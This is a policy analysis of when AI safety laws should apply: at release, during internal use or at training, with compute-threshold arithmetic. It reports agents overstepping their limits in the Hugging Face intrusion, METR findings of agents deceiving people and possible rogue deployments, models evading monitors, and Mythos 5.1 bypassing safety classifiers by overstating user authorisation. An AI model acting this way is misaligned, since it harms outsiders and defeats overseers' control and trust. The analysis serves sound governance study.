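There is little public evidence, partly because California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. If OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the state, journalists could not obtain the report through a public records request. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

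In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat some basic questions about implementation as still open more than ten months after the law took effect. These include which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how the state should sort the information it gets about incidents. They also write that California will need to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The internal-use summaries ought to be the state's best source on such automation, but outsiders can't tell how useful they have been.

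Published frameworks are weak evidence of SB 53's effect, because the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily. The law made the promises in them enforceable. Anthropic conducted a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before wide internal use in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. The review is the sort of step the law calls for, but Anthropic said the reason was early signs of very strong capabilities, so it may well have done the same without SB 53.

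Other states may copy the approach before there is better evidence. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among its examples.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: broad testing, narrow ban

None of the federal bills described here has become law, and any that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The oldest, the Hawley–Blumenthal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would set up a demanding test programme but apply it only in narrow circumstances.

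The bill would have the federal government run standardised and classified evaluations, test models with attacks at least as strong as real-world jailbreaks, and arrange third-party assessments, according to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*. The government would also have to prepare containment plans and options for extreme cases, including possible nationalisation. Anyone who deployed an advanced system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

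But the bill counts only access outside the developer's custody as deployment. Kwon and Casper observe that the programme would test for scheming and loss of control, risks that internal use can create. So the government could test for a model escaping its developer's control, but the bill would not ban using that model until the developer gave outsiders access. They also criticise the bill for treating deployment as a single event, when access often widens gradually.

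### The FRONTIER Act: a wider trigger and a power to stop

The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act, would put much of the state template into federal law and go considerably further on internal use. Its lead sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to committees on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced, and it does not appear to have advanced since.

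The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026) would also treat a company as a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run. To count as large, a company must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. This would cover more companies that rely on investors' money than the state threshold does, but it would still exclude a start-up with no revenue.

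A large developer would have to publish a framework within one year of enactment or 90 days of first qualifying, whichever is later. A large cluster can perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days, so a newcomer could finish its first frontier model and use it for weeks before its framework was due. This could happen only once per company, because the framework would then apply to its later models too.

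The bill drops the word "extensively" and would require a framework to cover how the developer uses its risk assessments to decide whether to deploy a model and "whether to internally utilize such model". Taken literally, this covers even the first engineer's use of the model for real work, much as SB 1047 did. The bill does not define internal use, so it is somewhat unclear whether snapshots and testing count. But a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write minimum requirements for frameworks and could use them to specify what counts.

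The incident rules are also wider. Developers would have 72 hours to report unauthorised access to a model's weights or any loss of control of a model, whether or not anybody was hurt. The Hugging Face attack would very likely have qualified, regardless of what the safety exercise was designed to elicit.

Large developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of internal-use risks every three months, unless they and the Under Secretary agreed on another schedule. They would also need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, with a penalty of $10,000 a day for not having one. The transparency report would still be due at release, but developers could delay publishing it if they released the model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons and sent the report to the government.

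The bill would also require continuing outside assessment of "very large" developers, defined as companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to retain a verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary, which could see unredacted records and would report at least every six months. The organisation would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, which is harder than judging whether the company followed its own framework. The duty expressly includes risks from internal use. Because the assessment continues whatever stage a model has reached, it does not depend on identifying the day internal use began.

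The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day. This is the bill's strongest power, and it is unusual because its trigger is an official's judgment about risk. In principle, it could therefore apply at any point in a model's life.

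In practice, using the FRONTIER Act's power to stop a training run would depend on what the Secretary knows. The verification organisation would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, and incident reports might also give warning. But the bill doesn't require notice of planned training runs. Executive Order 14110 did, though it gave officials no power to stop them. The bill's definition of a frontier model might also cause trouble, because it covers a model that "was trained" with enough computing power and that somebody has made available or used in commerce. A developer could argue that a model still in its first training run meets neither condition, although that reading would leave the power over development with little purpose.

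The bill would also largely replace the state triggers. According to its summary, it would ban new state obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets.

### The White House framework: voluntary review before release

Under the White House framework that Executive Order 14409 called for, developers planning to release a model can give the government up to 30 days of access beforehand. The framework is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty, and a developer that plans no release has no obvious point at which to take part.

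In late July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the government was close to a final version of the framework. The review process and the definition of a frontier model were still uncertain, as was whether the framework would be voluntary in practice. Its status in December 2026 remains unclear. If companies came to expect trouble for skipping the review, the framework could work much like a market-entry trigger, but no statute would specify when the government's 30 days begin or what happens if officials dislike what they find.

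### The Sanders–Casar bill: a ban on development

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would intervene much earlier. It would bar any person or entity from acting to "develop or deploy" superintelligent AI, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders' office. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Axios reported on 3 September 2026 that the sponsors had not released the full text, and the bill had not become law by December.

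The two parts have different triggers. The pause would presumably start when the law took effect, but someone would have to define "advanced" development. If the definition used training compute, developers would know before starting a run whether it was allowed.

The ban is defined by capability. It would cover systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion is a lower bar than the word "superintelligence" suggests, and models already on sale might meet it on a generous reading.

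A developer usually can't know before training whether a model will have such abilities. A ban on developing such a model could therefore mean that the company breaks the law either when it starts the training run or when the model first shows the ability in a test. The second reading is fairer, but it would stop the company only after the dangerous model existed. It would also give developers a reason not to test, unless the law required testing at set points during training.

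A blanket ban on development would prevent a company from building such a system for its own use. It is less clear whether a company that already owned one could use it internally. If "deploy" had the same meaning as in the state laws, the company could argue that internal use was neither development nor deployment.

In a press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders defends the early trigger by citing the companies' own promises. In 2023, for instance, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology outpaced its safeguards. That promise sets a more workable trigger than a ban on a kind of system, because it applies once the developer can compare what a model does with the protections in place. A statute based on it would need to specify how often developers must make that comparison during training and who checks the result.

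## What does a duty that starts at release catch, and what happens before it?

The state laws described above require a developer to publish information about a model only when it releases that model. A duty that starts at release works well against the harm that outsiders could do with a model, but it does much less about what happens while only the developer can use it. In July 2026, for example, a model that OpenAI never meant to release broke into another company's systems.

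### What a release trigger does well

Regulators can see a release without the developer's help. Kwon and Casper add that a released model tends to stay the same for a while, because customers need a stable version. Test results from release should therefore still be roughly accurate a month later, which may not be true of a model that engineers retrain every few days.

By release, the developer has also finished the safeguards, some of which are part of the product rather than the model. When Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, its service passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Testing the bare model during training could not have shown whether this rerouting worked. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute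 and other organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the models before launch and found no universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many topics (Quartz, 2026).

Release is also when most potential criminals get access to a model. Lawrence Chan argues for earlier safeguards in METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. But he accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as cybercrime through a company's online service and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. He considers such testing probably necessary but not enough.

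Finally, a ban on release is a strong sanction. A developer that has spent heavily on training usually needs customers to earn the money back, so a ban until it complies may worry it more than a fine. Losing access to customers also hurts quickly. Quartz, in an article on an export control directive, mentions a shutdown only days after the June launch, and Anthropic apologised to its customers while it worked to restore access. But the sanction is weaker if internal use already covers the model's cost, and useless if the company never planned to sell it.

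### How long do companies use models before release?

OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before launching it in March 2023, and during that time it both used the model and tested its safety. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* puts the end of GPT-4's pre-training about seven months before release, so those six months were nearly all of the time between the end of pre-training and release.

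*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says the internal period has become shorter since then, and gives GPT-5's three weeks of safety testing as an example. This is weak evidence, because three weeks is how long the outside evaluator METR had the model before release, and a note in the paper says OpenAI may have been testing it for longer. The exact period is unknown for most recent models.

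Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, six weeks after wide internal use began, and gave it only to selected partners. The general public had no access to any model of that class until Fable 5 came out in June, 15 weeks after wide internal use began.

METR's estimate of an average gap of about two months between the best internal and best public models comes from its first Frontier Risk Report (May 2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluators had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. That is a much better basis for an estimate than launch announcements. But the figure compares the best models in each group at a few companies in early 2026, so it doesn't mean that each model is released after two months.

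Some models are never released. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had no plans to release a model it called "Model 2", which appears to be stronger than Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff used both models "heavily" for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. Anthropic described Model 2 as a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. It told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release.

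Stix and colleagues' prediction that companies would keep their best models to themselves therefore looks somewhat better than it did in the spring. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews in which 20 participants clearly addressed the question. Half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, and only 20% expected public release. The sample is small, and these were forecasts. One participant expected companies to keep the large model and sell cheaper distilled models trained to imitate it. A test at release would then examine only the distilled models, even though staff would still be using the original.

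A duty that starts at release also takes longest to cover the models that worry their developers most, because a careful developer will rightly hold back a dangerous model for longer. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In August, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities.

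### METR's argument, risk by risk

Chan's essay argues that ordinary products mainly endanger the customer, while a powerful AI model can harm the public even if its developer only possesses it or uses it internally. He therefore recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use at the latest. In January 2025 these risks were mostly a forecast, but there is now some evidence for each of them.

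Theft can happen as soon as the weights exist. Chan points out that a company can end the danger from a model's use by withdrawing it from customers or telling staff to stop using it. But the weights can still be stolen unless the company destroys them, and it paid a great deal to make them. Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. Chan also accepts that secrecy gives some protection. These points show that the risk of theft doesn't peak before release, but it still exists before then.

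In practice, the gap may be small for a company that already sells a model, because much of the security around that model, such as guarded servers and vetted staff, should protect the next one too. The gap is widest for a company that has never released anything. Theft is therefore a good reason to start security duties early, but not to start every other duty early.

Insiders are the next risk. Chan worried that employees might misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, and that a few people might secretly decide how to use a very powerful one. Some employees have access to "helpful-only" versions. Kwon and Casper add that staff may be able to rewrite a system's standing instructions or connect it to new tools.

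The clearest evidence concerns access, not misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had this access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors could not have screened out even a would-be attacker with basic technical training. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, which would make any misuse harder to find afterwards. The state laws do not count access as deployment if it mainly serves to develop or evaluate a model, so a developer could probably give this many people an unreleased model without deploying it in the legal sense.

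Chan's third concern was loss of control. He warned that AI agents inside a company might sabotage research, copy their own weights to outside computers or recruit human helpers, and that some of this could happen even during training. METR examined this possibility at the four companies in February and March 2026. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or approval, and plausibly had a motive to do so. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

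METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain lasting power. The behaviour so far looks more like reckless cheating than a plan to take over, but it can still do real damage when the agent is capable.

Monitoring helps, but it is hard to say for how long. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat its monitors and managed to disable or fool some of them with modest effort. The monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning, so METR judged that the models of the time would find it very hard to do the same. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra later reported that Astra has more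 control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI also found Astra better behaved overall, so this result mainly raises concerns about the monitors.

Chan's essay mentions faster AI research only in passing, but others have since made it central to the case for earlier duties. METR found that by early 2026, agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies. They completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when the results were easy to check, but they were weaker at strategic judgment. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite an Anthropic figure that staff became four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview.

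Such figures need caution if they come from staff surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report partly for relying on a staff survey, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it left out Mythos Preview, which staff began to use widely that month. By August, Anthropic was reporting signs that its models' ability to automate research was accelerating. It was also less confident about Model 2 than about earlier models, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

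A check at release would not affect the speed of this work. It might find flaws that an older internal model had introduced into a newer one, but Delaney and colleagues describe several ways such flaws could be hard to spot. A model that helps produce training data, write training code or grade other models could corrupt any of these, and the damage could build up over several generations. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 to generate data. An outside tester who had never heard of Model 2 would have little reason to look for its influence on a later product.

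### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, says the main driver of the July attack was an internal-only research model. The company calls the model Internal Model 1 and describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol itself played a smaller part.

The trouble started during training. On 12 May, an agent left a message for other agents through a channel that OpenAI had not meant them to use, and two weeks later an agent got onto the internet without permission. One internal team noticed some of this in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant it was, and OpenAI resumed testing the models' hacking ability, using weaker safeguards than customers' versions have to find out what the models could do.

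Between 10 and 12 July, the agents got into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the intrusion to its models the next day. It quarantined the model's weights and delayed other training runs. It says the events did not affect its products or its customers' data.

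In this incident, a model that no outsider could use harmed outsiders. A duty triggered by release would never have applied to Internal Model 1, however strict the duty was. Some rules on internal use might not have applied either. If internal use means doing useful work for the company, it had arguably not begun, because the agents were in training and then in tests. SB 1047's duties before use would have had the same problem, since the bill exempted training and reasonable evaluation. However, its requirements for security and a shutdown capability would have applied earlier if the model was large enough. A rule meant to cover cases like this has to apply during testing.

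Based on its own later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the attack. If that is right, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards on the products its customers used. But it could not have switched on every safeguard while testing the model's ability to hack, because testers learn little about that ability if the model refuses to hack. The tests needed stronger containment. OpenAI has since introduced stricter isolation, monitoring of agents' full activity, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

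One incident can't prove that a law would have helped. OpenAI already had rules and controls against this behaviour, and a company with a legal duty to contain its models could have made the same mistakes. A duty might have made someone more likely to pass on the warning signs from May, but that depends on what the duty required and who checked compliance.

Legislators can also set the wrong limits on a duty after such an event. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and named the attack as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government orders it. But developers would have to report only dangerous events that occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".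 The attack grew out of structured testing, so OpenAI could have argued that the reporting duty did not apply.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, the California and New York statutes and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and found three gaps in how they deal with internal use. One is unclear scope, which previous sections covered. For example, the state laws don't define "extensively".

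The rules also assess a model at fixed points, while the model keeps changing. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January. During February, it trains the model further on its own code, connects it to more tools and has it direct other models. No single change seems important, but by March the model can do far more than the one the company assessed. The company may also have made several variants for different teams. The American statutes let the company decide which changes matter enough to disclose between its regular reports. The EU's Code of Practice mentions changes such as access to additional tools, but the company still judges whether its earlier safety case holds.

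Released models change too, so this gap also exists after release, but it is smaller. Customers notice when a product suddenly behaves differently, and they complain if their own software stops working. Employees may also notice when an internal model changes, but they have less reason to tell anyone outside the company.

The remaining gap is a lack of information. To decide whether a law covers an internal model, an authority needs to know how much computing power went into it, what it can do and how the company uses it. But under several of these rules, the authority can demand those details only from a company the law already covers. It also has no reason to ask if it doesn't know the model exists.

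Kwon and Casper are right about the rules they examined, but the problem comes from how those rules grant officials the power to ask questions, not from internal use itself. In January 2024, the Commerce Department surveyed companies it had identified as building or planning large models, without needing to know about any particular model first. Only a few companies can train frontier models, and their names are mostly public, so an authority with a general power to question them could begin by asking each one what its most capable model is and who uses it. The problem is harder to solve for a company that nobody has heard of.

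An authority with a general power to ask questions still depends on the answers it gets. Kwon and Casper note that incident reports reveal failures but not the normal operations that came before them, and that whistleblowers must recognise a problem and risk their careers to report it. The Hugging Face case also shows that a company's leaders may not know what its agents are doing. If an official had asked OpenAI's management in June whether its agents were communicating without permission, management might have honestly given the wrong answer.

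### Few users, accountable staff and eventual release

A defender of the release trigger could reply that internal use involves far fewer people. This is a strong argument when the risk is misuse, because a criminal who wants a model's help is much more likely to be among its millions of customers than among a few thousand employees. It is a poor argument about loss of control, since a model can do a great deal even when few people use it. Over a thousand agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI describes as involving dangerous actions "that no human directed".

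Staff are also easier to hold to account than strangers. An employer knows who they are, can log what they do and can dismiss them, and Kwon and Casper accept that this is why companies tolerate weaker safeguards internally. The argument depends on the company doing these things, and in the contractor case Anthropic had left the vetting to vendors and logging was off. Holding an employee to account also does little about an agent that exceeds its instructions. In monitored internal use, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It reports that these incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

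Most important models do reach the public, so a duty that starts at release usually applies to them late rather than never. GPT-4, Opus 4.6 and Astra all came out, and Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to everyone once it had added safeguards. If the wait is two months and nothing irreversible happens in that time, the public loses little. This is the best defense of a duty at release, but it was more convincing when the main examples of unreleased models were hypothetical. It holds for companies' main products, but probably not for all the models they train. Anthropic has made many exploratory versions, and in May and June OpenAI was training several research models that it had no plan to release.

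A developer can keep using a model internally after releasing it. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model by its work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not customers can use it too. A model that has been on sale for months still counts if the developer also lets it change the developer's training code. An assessment of the public version may reveal little about that use, because customers don't give the model access to the developer's code.

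## What can a duty that starts at training achieve, and does compute pick out the right models?

Before a training run starts, a developer knows much more about the run than about the model it will produce. A law can therefore require measures such as notice and security at that point, but it can't expect a reliable assessment of the model's safety. Compute is one of the few relevant facts available this early, which helps explain why the EU and the US states use it as their threshold. However, it is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do.

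### What a developer knows before the run

Companies plan large runs carefully because mistakes are expensive. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million in chip rental, on fairly optimistic assumptions and without counting staff or experiments. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study of the same name for the European Commission's research service, estimate that a developer can be reasonably sure one to three weeks before pre-training that the model will exceed a threshold. They also suggest that companies typically decide three to four weeks ahead how many chips a run will get. Both timing estimates rest on limited public information and informal talks with company employees, but they suggest that an authority could expect up to a month's warning.

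The developer can also forecast the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Formulas called scaling laws, fitted to earlier models, give the loss to expect from a given amount of compute. The relationship between compute and loss is fairly dependable. In a comparison of 231 language models that Erben and colleagues reproduce, larger runs clearly tend to reach a lower loss.

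But a law on severe risks is about particular abilities, such as finding flaws in a bank's software or guiding a novice through making a pathogen, and loss predicts these poorly. Heim and Koessler describe compute as imperfectly correlated with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Models have got worse at some tasks as they got larger, and an ability can seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Erben and colleagues add that compute gives a rough forecast of average performance across many tests but doesn't reliably predict performance on any one of them.

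A developer may therefore correctly forecast that its next model will be better overall and still be surprised by what it can do. Risk also depends on facts that no training plan contains, such as how many people want to misuse the model and how good the defences are.

### Which duties fit this stage?

A duty to give notice is the easiest to justify. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report how long training will take, how many chips of what type they will use, how fully they expect to use them, and the model's basic design. The authority could use this information to prepare for testing the model, though not to judge whether it is safe. If the authority needs four weeks to set up its tests and assign experts, it needs notice at least four weeks before the model is finished.

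Security also has to start early. Heim and Koessler think a law can require such precautions on the basis of compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if later tests show they were unnecessary. Guarding a harmless model too closely wastes some money, but that is a smaller harm than losing a dangerous model, which the company can't get back.

Likewise, the ability to shut down a run is of little use if engineers build it after something has gone wrong. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was already causing trouble in training two months earlier. A duty to contain large training runs and be able to stop them would have applied then if the model was above the threshold, but outsiders don't know whether it was.

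A developer can also write a test plan before the training run that lists the dangerous abilities to test for, when to test for them during training, and which results would make the company pause. This doesn't require knowing how the model will turn out. Writing the plan early also has an advantage, because a company that has already spent the money on training has an interest in setting limits that the finished model will pass.

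Requiring a finding that the model will be safe does not suit the training stage. Heim and Koessler argue that, as a general rule, a crude measure of risk should trigger only duties that impose little burden and are easy to reverse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute. If officials had to approve each training run based on the model's predicted safety, they would have to either refuse most frontier runs for lack of evidence or accept the developer's own optimism. California's legislature tried a similar requirement in the early version of SB 1047 and then dropped it.

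A model could become dangerous during training, and a test at the end would then come too late. This is a reason to test snapshots of the model at set points in the run and to require the developer to pause after a bad result.

### What early coverage gains, and what it costs

The main benefit of a duty that starts at training is that it covers models nobody outside the company ever uses, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The authority learns that such a model exists, and nobody has to decide when its internal use became "extensive".

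One objection is that some reports would concern runs that fail or models that disappoint. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for compute-based oversight, argues that the burden is small because only a few companies can do frontier runs, each only one or two a year. That may be true of the very largest runs. But companies also train exploratory versions, as Anthropic does routinely. Some of these probably share one pre-training run and others may be too small to count, so it is hard to say how many notices they would produce. A one-page notice about a failed run takes little work, and the authority might even learn something from it about the state of the field. A full risk assessment for every abandoned experiment would be much harder to justify.

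Plans written before a model's abilities are known will also miss things, because a company can't plan a test for an ability that nobody expects. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest three reports: a first notice when the company has decided how many chips the training run will get, a fuller report after training, and another when the model is final. This would correct most outdated plans. But employees may start using an early snapshot long before the model is final, and none of the three reports is due then.

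The more serious drawback is that a duty at training doesn't show an authority how a model will later be used. The authority can learn from a notice that a model of a certain size will exist by the summer, but not whether it will be used in the autumn to summarise meetings or to rewrite the code that trains its successor. The company may not know yet either. If the law had no later trigger, the authority would have a fairly complete list of large models but no way to tell which deserved attention.

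### How to estimate training compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate before training starts:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per weight for each token. To process a token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, which takes about four more. The formula ignores some smaller calculations.

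Suppose a company plans to train a model with 500 billion (5 × 10^11) parameters on 40 trillion (4 × 10^13) tokens. The run will take 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both the EU threshold of 10^25 and the usual US threshold of 10^26.

The company then plans a smaller successor with 5 × 10^10 parameters, trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens. Training it takes 6 × 5 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a twentieth of the earlier run's compute and below both thresholds. The successor could still be the better model, for reasons explained below.

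Near a threshold, ordinary design choices determine whether a model is covered. If the company trained the larger model on 3 × 10^13 tokens, pre-training would take 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the US threshold. If post-training then made up a fifth of the total, roughly the share that Erben and colleagues report for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, above the threshold again.

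The formula also assumes that the model uses every weight for every token. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only some of the weights, so only those count in the formula. If the larger model used a tenth of its weights for each token, its pre-training would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the EU threshold but is far below the US one.

A separate, hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the share of their capacity in use. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that speed, 100,000 of them would take more than six weeks to train the larger model. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates, because the two rely on different records and a large mismatch would give the authority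 a reason to ask questions.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Compute is a single number that companies already calculate for their own planning. A test score would be a better guide to danger, but a model can't be tested before it is trained, and a company could aim for a low score without making the model much less capable. A company that cut compute to avoid the law would generally get a weaker model from the same methods and data. Compute also tracks spending, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Even Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a sceptical paper from an AI developer, accepts that outsiders can verify compute and that it is often available early.

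Large runs are also fairly hard to hide. A cloud provider can measure how much computing a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. This check doesn't work for companies that train on their own chips, so for them Erben and colleagues suggest a register of large computing clusters, protection for whistleblowers, and a search for models that perform better than expected from their reported compute. The search requires access to the models, so it would do little to uncover an internal model that a company never reported. Erben and colleagues conclude that authorities probably can't verify everything without new laws or international agreements.

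### More capability from less training compute

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who published a critique of compute thresholds in 2024, calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Developments since then have strengthened her case, some more than others.

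The slowest is more efficient training, as better data and designs let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Heim and Koessler reply that such progress is gradual and that regulators can adjust for it. Companies at the frontier also tend to use the compute they save to train larger models, so the most advanced models may still be the ones with the most compute. That reply works if the law is meant to identify the most advanced models, but not if it is meant to catch every model above a certain level of danger, because the compute needed to reach that level falls each year.

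Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success, has had a faster effect. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), an article from a nonprofit that tracks AI development, most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. New methods for training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then let developers cut pre-training about tenfold and keep the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get equal results with $20 million and $2 million. The figures are rough, and the saving varies from test to test.

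In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% for any large model that they knew of. That advice is now out of date. The 2025 study, which Heim co-wrote, recommends counting by default all compute that directly contributes to changes in the weights. He and his co-authors admit that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

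Distillation is a bigger problem for a threshold based on size. A small model trained to imitate a large one gains much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this as separating a model's capabilities from the original training run. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models explicitly, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

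### Computing at the time of use

A developer can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute on each task. The model can reason through more steps, or make many attempts and keep the best. Researchers call this inference scaling, because running a trained model is called inference.

Ord (2025) gives a rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that ten times as much computing per task improves performance about as much as five times as much pre-training. For the smaller successor above, a hundredfold increase in computing per task would be equivalent to about 25 times as much pre-training. The model would then perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than its larger predecessor, but would legally remain a 6 × 10^24 FLOP model. Across the range of results in the studies behind Ord's rule, the equivalent training compute would be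 anywhere from 6 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

Ord warns that this is only a rough guide. Extra computing helps most with long, methodical tasks and with answers that are easy to check, and many techniques stop helping after a certain point. But programming and mathematics are among the tasks it helps most, and both are central to AI research. Cost is also less of an obstacle inside the company, because few customers would pay for a thousand times the usual computing, while a developer with its own data centres can use that much on a few problems that matter to its next model.

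Heavy use is also getting easier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity itself had grown 2.6-fold. Adding other software also increases what a model can do. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives the example of a hacking agent that outperforms the model inside it because it has tools for spotting weaknesses and enough computing to try many attacks.

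*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the rules that use training compute and found that none of them attaches a duty to computing at the time of use. Ord points out that adding it to the threshold would make coverage depend partly on how people use the model, which a developer can't know before training. Ord considers a two-part test that would cover models above 10^26 FLOP and also models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, that developers have trained to benefit from long reasoning. This test would probably cover the successor in the example, and a developer could apply it in advance because it plans its post-training too. But the test would need a definition of that kind of training, and it would be less simple than a single number.

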